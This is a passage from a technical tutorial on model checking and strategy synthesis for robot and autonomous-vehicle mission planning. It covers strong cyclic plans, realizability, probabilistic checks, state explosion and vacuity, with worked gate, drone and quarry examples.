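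Stopping partway through a safe plan doesn't break the rule, because a condition that is true throughout the plan is also true up to the point where it stops. But the system may then get into danger by repeating a failed action, as the diver did, or by pursuing a new goal it receives when it has just enough oxygen or battery left to get home. The earlier check didn't cover plans that start from that state.

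Engineers can run the check with and without the goal constraint, and interpret the results differently. A counterexample with the constraint is a route to the goal that breaks the rule, and if none of its steps can be removed, the planner could choose it unchanged. A counterexample without the constraint matters if a failure, a delay or a new order could lead the system into it. The case of the diver with a blurred photograph is therefore more of a concern than that of the diver who enters with one tank, because it takes only one piece of bad luck, while the other diver would have to ignore the plan from the start.

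The dispute arises because these models describe everything the system could do but not how it chooses. Braman's automata for the rover and the Titan probe, by contrast, include the rules for switching tactics. Each run of these automata is therefore something the modelled system could actually do, and a run that enters the unsafe set counts as a fault even if the mission never reaches its goal.

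## Will the goals still be achieved if the environment does not cooperate?

Suppose a vehicle has to photograph a site behind a gate that somebody else opens and closes. If an engineer uses PAT to check whether the vehicle can reach the site, PAT picks whichever gate position helps the vehicle, as it would with an ocean current. The plan it returns works only if the gate happens to be open.

Requiring every run to reach the site, by contrast, is too strict. The requirement fails even if the gate never closes, because the model also includes runs in which the vehicle drives away. Operators need to know whether the vehicle can choose its moves so that it reaches the site whatever the others do.

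### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan for actions that can have more than one outcome. Each plan is a policy, a rule that picks the next action in each state. Once the engineer has fixed the policy, only the environment's choices can vary, and a CTL formula can test which kind of plan it is.

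| Kind of plan | What it guarantees | Formula to check on the plan's runs |
|---|---|---|
| weak | Some run reaches the goal. | EF goal |
| strong | Every run reaches the goal. | AF goal |
| strong cyclic | From every state the plan leads to, some run reaches the goal. | AG EF goal |

The last formula assumes that the system stays at the goal once it gets there.

Suppose each try at the gate either takes the vehicle through or leaves it outside. Trying once is a weak plan. No strong plan exists, because the gate may be closed every time. Trying until the gate opens is a strong cyclic plan, because each new try may succeed.

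A strong cyclic plan is certain to succeed only if the environment is fair. In *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, D’Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) describe an environment as fair if, whenever the system repeats an action forever, each possible outcome of that action keeps occurring. A formula for this assumption must apply to each state separately. Suppose the vehicle must pass two gates in a row, and a closed second gate sends it back to the start. If the first gate always opens and the second never does, the action "try a gate" keeps both succeeding and failing, yet the vehicle never gets through. A formula that did not distinguish between states would allow this pattern.

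Fairness is a more reasonable assumption when chance decides the outcome than when an opponent does. In their *AI Planning* lecture slides, Helmert and Nebel use the example of hitting a coconut that may or may not break. An opponent who controlled the outcome could keep the coconut from ever breaking, however many times it was hit.

Fairness also sets no limit on the number of tries. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that if every action has a cost, a plan that is certain to succeed can still have no upper limit on its cost. Suppose the vehicle has enough charge for only three tries. If the gate is closed each time, the vehicle is stuck outside with no charge. An engineer who leaves the battery out of the model would miss this and find a strong cyclic plan that no longer exists once the battery is included.

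A stronger assumption can make the same plan strong. If the gate is never closed more than twice in a row, three tries are always enough. Under the definition in *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* (2024), every execution of a strong plan must reach the goal within some fixed number of steps. If any action can fail and change nothing, and there is no limit on failures, no strong plan exists for a goal that is not already true.

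### Working backwards from the goal

Now add a side road around the gate. It takes two moves and is always open, and each move or try at the gate uses 1 unit of charge. To find the states from which the vehicle can force its way to the site, a program starts at the goal and works backwards. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, set out the computation as follows, where T₀ is the set of goal states:

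Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ together with every state in which some action has all its outcomes in Tᵢ

The program repeats this step until it adds nothing new.

| Step | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the site | This is the goal. |
| 1 | halfway along the side road with 1 or 2 units | The next move reaches the site. |
| 2 | outside the gate with 2 or 3 units | Taking the side road leads to a state from step 1. |
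| 3 | none | With 1 unit, either action may leave the vehicle stranded. |

Replacing "all its outcomes" with "some outcome" gives the states that have at least a weak plan. This adds one state, in which the vehicle is outside the gate with 1 unit of charge. If the vehicle runs out of charge before it reaches the site, it has no plan of any kind.

A program can find strong cyclic plans by starting with the states that have a weak plan and deleting every action that could lead outside that set. It then removes the states that no longer lead to the goal, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

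The result also shows when the vehicle can risk trying the gate. With 3 units, it can try once, because if the gate is closed, it is still outside with 2 units, which is enough for the side road. With 2 units, it must take the side road immediately. A search for the shortest witness would return the route through the gate in both cases.

With 1 unit, the sensible choice is to try the gate anyway. Aminof and colleagues call this a best-effort policy, which follows a strong plan where one exists and a weak plan otherwise. No other policy does at least as well against every possible environment and better against some. Such a policy always exists, so a program can return one even when the system cannot force the goal.

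FONDANT saves memory by storing only the minimal states of each set. For example, if 2 units of charge are enough at a position, it doesn't need to store the same position with 3. The researchers compared it with leading planners on 222 strong-planning problems and 47 best-effort problems. It solved at least as many problems of each type as the other planners did, but it was slower on small and medium-sized problems and faster only on larger ones.

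### Specifications as a game

Many robot missions have no final state. A patrol robot, for example, must visit its rooms again and again while it reacts to what it senses. Engineers write such missions in linear temporal logic (LTL) and divide the variables between the environment and the system. In each turn, the environment sets its variables, then the system reads them and sets its own. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever values the environment sets.

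Könighofer's *Debugging Formal Specifications* contrasts this with satisfiability, which requires only one sequence of inputs and outputs that fulfils the specification. The two original goals of the mine pump are satisfiable because the water may never rise, but unrealizable because the mine can produce high water and methane at the same time.

Robot specifications usually have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the robot meets its guarantees". For the gate, the guarantees might be that the vehicle eventually gets through and never drives into a closed gate. Without an assumption, these guarantees are unrealizable. The assumption G F open, "the gate is open again and again", is enough if the vehicle can pass in the same turn it sees the gate open. If the vehicle needs one more turn, the environment can open the gate for only one turn at a time, and the vehicle will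 always be too late. The engineer would then need to assume that the gate is open for two turns in a row again and again, G F (open and X open).

An "if … then" specification also counts as satisfied when its assumptions fail. A vehicle can therefore meet the specification by parking where it stops the gate from opening, without ever getting through. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) note in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools, which construct strategies automatically, often return such strategies. Their algorithm accepts only strategies that always leave the environment able to do what the engineer assumed it would do repeatedly.

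Engineers can write the strategy themselves or have a large reasoning model write it, instead of using a synthesis tool. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models outperform such tools. Testing a finished strategy is an ordinary model-checking problem, and engineers can check each guarantee separately.

### What an unrealizable specification returns

In the games that D'Ippolito and colleagues describe, one of the two players has a winning strategy from each state, so if the system has none, the environment has one, called a counterstrategy. Unlike a counterexample, which is a single run, a counterstrategy specifies a response to everything the system might do.

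Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, give an example with four requirements for a robot in a building:

1. The robot starts at the left end of the hallway with its camera on.
2. If it senses a person, it must not be in region r5.
3. Its camera must always be on.
4. It must visit the goal region at the right end again and again.

The robot can reach the goal region only through r5, so the environment wins by always showing the robot a person. The robot can move around the rooms on the left forever without breaking a rule, but it never reaches the goal. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this livelock. In the other kind of failure, deadlock, the robot ends up in a state where every move breaks a rule.

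The counterstrategy is easy to understand in this example, but for a large specification it can be too complicated to read. Engineers may then prefer a minimal unsynthesizable core, which is a set of requirements that no controller can meet, but that some controller could meet if any part of the set were removed. Here the core contains the starting position, the rule about people and the goal, but not the camera rule. An older method would have identified the right goal but highlighted all the safety rules, including the camera rule.

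One way to find a core is to leave out one requirement at a time, as with conflicting goals, but test whether the rest are realizable instead of searching for one run. Raman and Kress-Gazit also use satisfiability solvers, which can narrow down the cause without repeated realizability tests.

Tools can report the results directly to the person who wrote the mission. The robot tool LTLMoP translates structured English sentences into LTL, and earlier tools already highlighted the part of the specification that caused the failure. Another form of feedback lets the user play the robot against a simulated hostile environment. A user who loses a few times because of the person sensor will probably see the problem.

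The user can then weaken the rule about people, drop the goal, or add the assumption that the way through r5 is clear again and again. Adding the assumption doesn't change the building, so the user needs a reason to believe it. The repair program in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) can revise assumptions about what the robot's own skills achieve, but it can't change a set of "hard" assumptions.

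### Conflicts that the system cannot avoid

The usual definition of a boundary condition depends only on which runs exist, not on who causes the condition. In *Unavoidable Boundary Conditions*, Cirelli, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2025) argue that this definition is too weak and give a stronger one that uses realizability. Informally, a condition is unavoidable if the system has no strategy that prevents it.

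Two ordinary boundary conditions of the original mine-pump goals illustrate the difference:

| Condition | Can the pump controller avoid it? |
|---|---|
| F (high and methane) | No. The mine decides both. |
| (high and not methane and X not pump) or F (methane and X pump) | Yes, by running the pump only when the water is high and there is no methane. |

The second condition describes mistakes that a sensible controller would not make, so an engineer can ignore it. It is also the formula that remained a boundary condition after Letier's repair. A realizability check can confirm that the repair removed the conflict, because the pump rule in the table satisfies both repaired goals.

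Cirelli and colleagues report that their definition reduces the number of conditions that existing search programs produce by a non-trivial amount. They also use unavoidable conditions to guide repairs to unrealizable specifications, and relate these conditions to counterstrategies and unrealizable cores. For the pump, a core would contain the two goals, and in a counterstrategy the mine would produce high water and methane together. The unavoidable condition, F (high and methane), describes the situation for which the engineer has to write an exception.

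### Putting a number on chance

A game models the environment as an opponent, but a gate that is open most of the time does not act against the vehicle. If the engineer knows how often the gate is open, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of success. The simplest model is a Markov chain, a transition system in which every move has a probability and there are no choices to make. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the "some run" and "every run" of CTL with probabilities. P ≥ 0.99 [F site] means that the vehicle reaches the site with a probability of at least 0.99, and P=? [F site] is a query that returns the probability itself.

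Suppose the gate is open with probability 0.8 on each try, independently of the others, and there is no side road. The vehicle fails three times in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so it succeeds within three tries with probability 0.992. Four tries raise this to 0.9984, so an operator who requires at least 0.999 has to allow five tries.

| Chance that the gate is open | Success within three tries | Average number of tries if there is no limit |
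|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 100 |

If the vehicle can try any number of times, it has a strong cyclic plan in all three rows and succeeds with probability 1. The strong cyclic check therefore gives the same result for a gate that is usually open and one that is almost always closed.

These figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. If a guard instead locks the gate all day on one day in five, the first try still succeeds with probability 0.8, but three tries on the same day are no better than one. To represent this, the engineer has to add a variable for whether the gate is locked that day.

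*QANAD* (2024) describes a similar problem in a hospital, where two mobile robots deliver medicine and small equipment by either of two routes. A single robot could not meet the required reliability on either route, so the researchers preferred to send both. At least one door is normally open, but if both are accidentally closed, neither robot can continue.

If the system still has choices to make, the model becomes a Markov decision process, in which the system picks an action and chance determines the outcome. The checker calculates the highest probability of achieving the goal under any policy and can return the policy that gives it. For the vehicle with the side road, this probability is 1 with 2 or 3 units of charge, 0.8 with 1 unit and 0 with none. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, finds a clear trend towards using the method to produce policies as well as to check finished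 systems. One of its examples is a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

### Three robots in a warehouse

*Model Checking of vGOAL* compares model checking with and without probabilities on the same logistics system. Three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station, and a fourth software agent grants permission to enter each location so the robots don't collide. A robot can pick, drop, move or charge, and each action can fail. A failed pick is harmless, but one kind of failed move crashes the system.

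The researchers checked two properties with both NuSMV and Storm:

- Some run without errors completes all the deliveries. In PCTL, this has a probability greater than 0.
- The robots' battery levels and locations are safe in every reachable state. In PCTL, they stay safe with probability 1.

The first property guarantees no more than a weak plan does, because it holds even if the deliveries succeed only when every action works. The second must hold under every combination of failures in the model. A system that passes both checks is therefore safe in every case the model covers, but it might rarely complete its deliveries.

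Whether something has a probability above 0, and whether the system stays safe with probability 1, depend here only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. Storm would return the same answers whether a robot picked up its workpiece 99% of the time or 1%. To learn how often the deliveries succeed, an operator would have to request the probability itself. That number would need careful interpretation, because the translation into a Markov chain assigns probabilities to the robots' own choices as well as to failures.

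The two versions of the first property are also not quite equivalent. The printed CTL formula, EG (non-errors → EF liveness), doesn't require the run that completes the deliveries to be error-free. If the robots could finish only after a harmless docking error, the CTL formula could be true while the PCTL formula was false. The formula E [non-errors U (non-errors and liveness)] would express the intended property.

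The experiments ran on a 2020 MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory. These are four of the ten scenarios with published times:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the NuSMV model | NuSMV check | Storm check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s | 7 s |
| 2, all from the same station | 8,484 | 18 min | 28 s | 62 s |
| 2, from both stations | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s | 5 min 48 s |
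| 3, from both stations | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min | 36 min |

NuSMV was faster than Storm in every scenario, but building the model took most of the time. The translator has to work out the robots' possible decisions in each new state before either checker can start.

To find errors sooner, the researchers first check smaller missions: each robot alone with its whole list of deliveries, then all three robots together with one delivery each. Checking the 3 + 8 = 11 small models for the largest scenario took about 25 minutes in total instead of more than seven hours. An error in any of them shows that the full specification is faulty, but it may still be faulty if they contain no errors, because a fault may appear only when one robot is on its second delivery and another is still on its first.

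### Probabilities in a goal tree

Engineers can also calculate the chance of success from a tree of goals, called a goal model. In *GODA*, Mendonça, Rodrigues and colleagues start with a goal model whose lowest-level tasks each have an estimated probability of success. Their software translates the model into a Markov chain and calculates the probability that the system eventually achieves the top goal. Annotations specify how the parts combine, for example in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. The annotation n@k allows up to k tries at n. If each try at the task "pass the gate" independently has a 0.8 probability of success, marking the task @3 raises its success probability to 0.992.

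If the vehicle reaches the gate with probability 0.95, gets through it with probability 0.992, and takes a usable photograph with probability 0.9, and the three steps are independent, the mission succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.992 × 0.9, or about 0.85. A gate that is always open would raise this by less than 0.01, while a perfectly reliable camera would raise it to about 0.94.

GODA prepares such formulas in advance and leaves the task probabilities as parameters. During operation, the system only has to insert its latest estimates, and it can switch to an alternative with a better chance of achieving the goal. The researchers applied the method to Mobee, an app for sharing live information about public transport, and to larger artificial models. Evaluating a model with 2,000 lowest-level tasks took less than 35 milliseconds and 240 kilobytes of memory.

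This is much faster than the vGOAL checks because the calculation follows the tree instead of searching all combinations of states. But multiplying the probabilities along the tree gives the right answer only if the tasks don't affect one another. If two extra tries at the gate use the charge that the camera needs, the three steps are no longer independent, and 0.85 is too high. The engineer then has to go back to a model that includes the battery.

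## How large a mission can be checked?

Every yes-or-no fact in a model doubles the number of possible states. Ten facts give up to about a thousand states, 20 about a million, and 40 about a trillion. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on the size of mission that engineers can check.

The order of visits adds to the problem. A vehicle can visit n sites in n! orders, but a model checker doesn't have to follow every order in full, because it can skip states it has already explored. If a state records only the sites visited so far and the vehicle's current position, many orders pass through the same states. Far fewer orders share states when the state also records the remaining energy, because different routes use different amounts.

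| Sites | Possible orders | States without energy | States if every route uses a different amount of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 81 | 326 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,121 | 9,864,101 |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 245,761 | 3.6 trillion |

Different kinds of detail multiply one another's effect on the size of the problem. *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) describes tests of a planner that chooses both a robot's actions and its software configuration. The researchers first increased the map size and the numbers of configurations, requirements and actions separately. When they combined the largest numbers of configurations, requirements and actions, they had to use smaller maps.

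### Five survey areas on an underwater vehicle

Bride and colleagues timed PAT on the Jetson TX2, a low-power chip fitted in a customised REMUS-100. Their simpler model chooses only the order of the survey areas, while the detailed one also chooses where the vehicle enters and leaves each area. These averages of five runs come from their paper of November 2020:

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit points | Memory for the detailed model |
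|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s | 11 MB |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s | 67 MB |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s | 384 MB |
| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s | 796 MB |

The extra detail makes the search about 1,800 times as long for five areas. To see why, suppose the vehicle can enter an area at any of four corners and leave at any of the other three. Each area then has 12 entry and exit combinations, so the number of plans for five areas rises from 120 to 120 × 12⁵, or about 30 million.

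The REMUS-100 cruises at only 5.4 km/h, so Bride and colleagues conclude it has plenty of time to replan during a mission. They call the simpler model feasible, but the detailed one feasible only for fewer than three areas. That limit seems stricter than their results require. They aim for a planning time of less than a minute, which the detailed model achieves with four areas, and the vehicle travels only about 60 metres while it replans. Their own simulated mission had three areas, with entry and exit points computed by PAT. When a current raised the energy used in the first area from an expected 14,400 units to 23,284, PAT produced a new plan that left out one of the other two areas.

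A five-minute search is no problem before deployment. But if each further area multiplied the search time by seven, as the fifth did, checking a mission with eight areas would take more than a day on the same chip.

Onboard checks can be very fast if the model is tiny. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) reports planning times in milliseconds and at most 360 bytes of memory for the model checking. The model has 15 states, and the plans have two to four steps.

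### A satellite model too large to finish

The model that Havelund and colleagues checked for the Earth Observing 1 satellite has well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. For the search for overlapping uses of the data recorder, Havelund and colleagues published these times in 2009:

| States explored | One processor | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
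| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Spin found no overlap, but both searches were incomplete, even with bitstate hashing to save memory. With this method, Spin uses each state to calculate a few positions in a large array of bits and sets those bits to 1, instead of storing the full state. If all the bits for a new state are already 1, Spin treats the state as visited and skips it. Different states can share the same bits, so Spin sometimes skips a state it has never visited, along with any states reachable only from it.

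When a search is incomplete, any fault Spin finds is real, but if it finds none, there may still be one in the states it missed. Havelund and colleagues write that Spin can verify the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability". To support that claim, they would have to know what share of the states Spin visited and whether the missed states were more likely than the visited ones to contain a fault.

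Later tests on a model of the same satellite's planning software give reason for caution. In *Tackling Large Verification Problems with the Swarm Tool*, Holzmann, Joshi and Groce counted how many of the model's 3,915 control states a search reached. A control state is a point that a single process in the model can be at, regardless of the other processes. A single search with 64 MB for the bit array reached only 8% of them. Their program Swarm, which runs many small searches in different orders, reached 83% within an hour. Even 100% would not mean that Spin had reached every combination of control states.

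A single long search can also miss an error that a different search finds quickly. Holzmann and colleagues had a model of an experimental processor with a known error about 350 steps from the start. A hashed search with 32 GB of memory ran for 34 days and explored over 100 billion states without finding it. Swarm found it within seconds because one of its searches tried the options in reverse order.

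In the 2010 paper *Swarm Verification Techniques*, Holzmann, Joshi and Groce hid 100 targets at random among about 4 billion states. One search with 32 MB of memory found four of them, while 81 searches of the same size, each in a different random order, found them all. Real faults may be harder to find, because some occur only after a long and unusual sequence of events. Still, an engineer who can't search every state will probably learn more from many varied searches than from one long one.

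### Making the search smaller

Before settling for a partial search, engineers can try to reduce the work. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012), in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, describe several of the main methods. Each has a cost:

| Method | How it saves work | What the engineer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search | A compact formula represents a whole set of states. | Predictable memory use, since the formulas can also become huge. |
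| Partial order reduction | If the order of two independent actions makes no difference, the checker tries only one order. | Nothing, but it helps little if most actions affect each other. |
| Bounded search | A solver looks only for runs up to a chosen length. | Any conclusion about longer runs. |
| Dropping variables | The model leaves out variables that cannot affect the property. | The ability to check other properties that need them. |
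| Abstraction | The model treats similar states as one. | Detail, which may hide real faults or create false ones. |
| Bitstate hashing | The checker stores a few bits per state. | Proof that no fault exists. |
| Layers | Separate models cover planning and movement. | Faults that arise only from the two together. |

Map, Havelund and colleagues' translator, drops variables automatically. In the drilling rover's model, for example, it leaves out the name of the hole, which doesn't affect the plan. An engineer who later wanted to check that the rover never drills the same hole twice would have to put the name back.

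Abstraction, such as dividing a map into cells, requires more judgement. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for how large the cells can be. Its robots move from cell to cell on a grid, including diagonally. If a step is longer than a robot, the checker may miss a collision between steps. A diagonal step is √2 times the width of a cell, so the cells must be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2. For robots 0.4 metres long, the limit is about 0.28 metres, and the paper uses 0.255.

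One study checked five robots with crossing paths on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. The three cases without a fault had between 15,747 and 20,554 states, and the checker finished one of them in about half a second. In three other cases, it stopped when it found a collision, after at most 6,816 states.

These numbers are small for such a large grid. Five robots, each in one of 2,500 cells and facing one of eight directions, could be arranged in about 3 × 10²¹ ways. Few states are reachable because each check covers one choice of starting points, destinations and speeds, and the robots mostly follow routes that a path-finding algorithm has calculated. Checking other starting points or speeds would take further runs.

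The right level of detail is hard to guess in advance. Clarke and colleagues describe counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method that adjusts it automatically. The method starts with a coarse model. If the checker returns a counterexample that the detailed model does not allow, the method adds enough detail to exclude it and checks again.

### Replaying a faster planner's plan

Bride and colleagues drew on this method for aircraft and land vehicles, which may have to act before a model checker can finish. In their proposal, a fast planner that relies on rules of thumb generates a plan, and PAT replays it in the CSP# model. If the model allows every action in turn, PAT could have produced the plan itself, so the plan has every property that PAT has already proved for the whole model. For the survey mission, PAT had proved that the vehicle never hits an obstacle, runs out of battery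 or surfaces within 3 units of a hostile ship. If the replay fails, the program excludes that plan and has the planner generate another.

A replay follows one run, so a plan with 50 actions needs only 50 steps, however many states the model has. Bride and colleagues expect this to be much faster than model checking, but they report no timings. The accepted plan may not be optimal. Finding a plan that passes could also take a long time, because the planner may follow a failed plan with a nearly identical one that fails for the same reason. Even if no suggested plan passes, the goal may still be reachable.

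PAT must first prove the properties for the whole model, and that search may itself be too large. An engineer can avoid this by testing the safety rules directly on the replayed run, for example by checking whether a hostile ship is nearby whenever the vehicle surfaces. This is enough if the plan has only one possible run. If a current or another ship can change what happens, PAT has to follow every run the plan could lead to.

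### From one wheel loader to six vehicles

*Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, 2020) divides missions into layers. The example is a quarry where autonomous wheel loaders dig up stones and carry them to crushers. A path-finding program first finds routes around fixed obstacles and calculates how long each takes. The model checker UPPAAL then plans the mission using only the stops, tasks and travel times. A separate layer deals with moving obstacles, and Gu checks it statistically, using many simulated runs.

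Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu, in *TAMAA*, present the tool for the planning layer. It uses timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks, so UPPAAL can also check deadlines. But it assumes that each journey takes a fixed time and that the other layer prevents collisions. A loader that has to wait for another vehicle might therefore miss a deadline that the plan meets. They published these results in 2020, using a computer with 16 GB of memory:

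| Vehicles | Stops and tasks | States explored | Time to find a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of each | 20,363 | 0.2 s |
| 1 | 60 of each | 157,033 | 2.2 s |
| 1 | 100 of each | 712,721 | 14 s |
| 2 | 3 of each | 1,661 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 3 of each | 159,632 | 2.0 s |
| 4 | 3 of each | 2,058,132 | 5 h 36 min |
| 5 | 3 of each | out of memory | – |

The paper describes the growth with the number of stops and tasks as exponential, but the number of states rises only about as fast as the cube of that number. The order of the tasks must have been largely fixed, because if the loader could do 100 tasks in any order, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of finished tasks, and UPPAAL needed only 1.4 million states to check a rule on every run. The largely fixed order probably helps explain why TAMAA could plan 100 tasks in seconds, while PAT needed almost five minutes for five survey areas that the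 vehicle could visit in any order.

Other methods also scale well with the number of tasks when the number of robots is fixed. *Hierarchical Temporal Logic Task and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) plans for four robot arms by solving an optimisation problem instead of searching states, and its solving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks or more slowly. But model checking can be too slow even for a fixed team. Building the model for the three vGOAL robots took nearly seven hours with nine deliveries.

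To handle more vehicles, TAMAA's developers combined model checking with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents*, call the method MCRL. It works in four steps:

1. UPPAAL simulates random runs of the model.
2. The learning program rewards actions in runs that finish all the tasks and penalises actions in runs that get stuck. This produces a table with a score for each action in each state.
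3. The researchers add the table to the model, so that each vehicle takes the action with the highest score.
4. UPPAAL checks every run that is still possible.

In tests from 2020, MCRL needed about 3 minutes for four vehicles, while TAMAA needed over 5 hours. MCRL also handled six vehicles, and its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of vehicles. TAMAA was faster with three vehicles, but MCRL also allowed for tasks and journeys of uncertain length.

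The final check covers everything that can happen in the model while the vehicles follow the table, so a pass proves that the plan works in the model. A failure does not mean the mission is impossible, because MCRL may miss a valid plan if it simulates too few runs. The designers must judge from experience how many runs are enough.

A later version, MoCReL, added tasks that several vehicles perform together. *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) lists results for 21 quarry models with two to six vehicles. In 17 of them, the learned strategy passed the check that the vehicles always finish their work. MoCReL also deletes every table entry that the check did not use, which shrank one strategy from 103 MB to 0.05 MB and would help a vehicle with little memory.

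Checking a mission for four vehicles took less than half an hour when each task had a fixed duration, while checking one for three vehicles took almost five hours when durations could vary. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the varying durations, which allow events to happen in many more orders. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trucks in the smaller team could carry only a third as much and needed more trips. But even a small team can be hard to check, since one of the four failures involved only one wheel loader and one truck and still failed after 100,000 simulated runs.

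## Can a check pass for the wrong reason?

An exhaustive search that finds no violation proves that the property holds in the model, but it may hold for a reason the engineer didn't intend. Suppose a rescue drone has the rule "whenever it finds a survivor, it reports the position", written G (survivor → F reported). If the model confines the drone to an area where it can't find anyone, the rule holds on every run, even if the drone has no radio. A property passes vacuously when it holds only because the situation it describes never arises.

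### Rules that make no difference

The simplest test is to check whether the trigger can occur. The engineer gives the checker the claim G (not survivor). If this also holds, the drone never finds anyone and the first result was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the drone finds a survivor and, because the original rule holds, reports the position. The engineer can then see the rule being followed. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes MELA, a tool that adds such claims automatically when it checks a model with NuSMV.

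A rule may also hold for the wrong reason when its trigger does occur. For example, the drone might transmit a report every minute, whether or not it has found anyone. To detect this, the engineer replaces one part of the rule with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy, and reruns the check. If the stricter rule still holds, the replaced part made no difference.

| Replacement | Stricter rule | What it means if this still holds |
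|---|---|---|
| `reported` becomes false | G (not survivor) | The drone never finds a survivor. |
| `survivor` becomes true | G F reported | The drone keeps reporting, whatever it finds. |

The first row repeats the trigger test. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run vacuity checks as a standard step after a property passes.

The same replacement works for "every plan that reaches the goal is safe". *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* uses a formula equivalent to F g → G p, where g is the goal and p the safety condition. Replacing G p with "false" gives the claim that no run reaches the goal. If that claim holds, the safety check is bound to pass, so the method first checks that the goal is reachable.

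Some vacuous passes are harmless. The rule "if the battery runs flat, the drone sends a distress signal" may hold because the battery never runs flat, which is what the operators want. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out that some definitions of vacuity require heavy computation, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman address the related problem of separating important results from those users find meaningless.

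A rule can also be vacuous for one plan but not for the whole model. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example with an agent that learns to cross a grid. The agent must reach a goal square and avoid holes, and if it visits the `act` square, it must later visit the `reset` square. Two paths do this in eight moves. One visits `act` and then `reset`, and the other never visits `act`. Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward. Replacing `reset` with "false" turns the last rule into "never visit `act`", which only the second path satisfies, so the original rule is vacuous for that path.

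Bacchiani scores this as the share of successful runs on which the rule made no difference. The first path scores 0 and the second scores 1. A further measure is the lowest score any sufficiently successful policy could have. Here it is 0, so an agent that takes the second path was not forced to avoid `act`. If `act` stood for opening a sample container and `reset` for sealing it, the second path would obey the rule but give no evidence that the agent can seal a container.

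### Assumptions that contradict each other

A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the system meets its guarantees" passes for any guarantee if the assumptions contradict each other:

```
assumption 1:  G open        the gate is always open
assumption 2:  F (not open)  the gate closes at some point for maintenance
```

A check can pass because the assumptions contradict each other. No run then satisfies them all, so "if the assumptions hold, the vehicle reaches the site" is true of every run, and so is "if the assumptions hold, the vehicle is in two places at once". To test for this, an engineer can replace the guarantee with "false". If the specification still passes, no run satisfies the assumptions. The engineer can also search for a run on which the assumptions and the guarantee all hold, which doesn't exist if the assumptions are contradictory.

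Consistent assumptions can still exclude the situation a rule was written for. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example simplified from their work on hardware. A controller must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal or a previous grant. These rules are unrealizable because no controller can satisfy them if the environment sends the cancel signal forever. Assuming that the signal never comes, G (not cancel), makes them realizable, but a controller synthesized under this assumption would ignore the signal. Testing whether `cancel` can occur would reveal the problem. A better assumption is that after every request, the cancel signal is absent at some later step.

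One rule can also make another redundant. Suppose a vehicle must never be outside the harbour at night, and must have its lights on whenever it is outside the harbour at night. The second rule has no effect while the first applies. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) presents a way to detect such redundancy in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that makes synthesis efficient. The method needs only the specification, not a model of the system. Maoz and Shalom found that redundancy is common in benchmark specifications and that removing it can make synthesis much faster. An engineer should still find out why a rule is redundant before deleting it, because the vehicle will need the rule about lights if somebody later allows night trips.

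### Winning by breaking an assumption

A system can also satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false, like the vehicle that parks where it stops the gate from opening. Sometimes it only has to do nothing. Suppose a guard opens the gate when the vehicle calls:

```
assumption:  F (call and X open)  at some point the vehicle calls and the gate is open in the next step
guarantee:   F through            the vehicle gets through
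```

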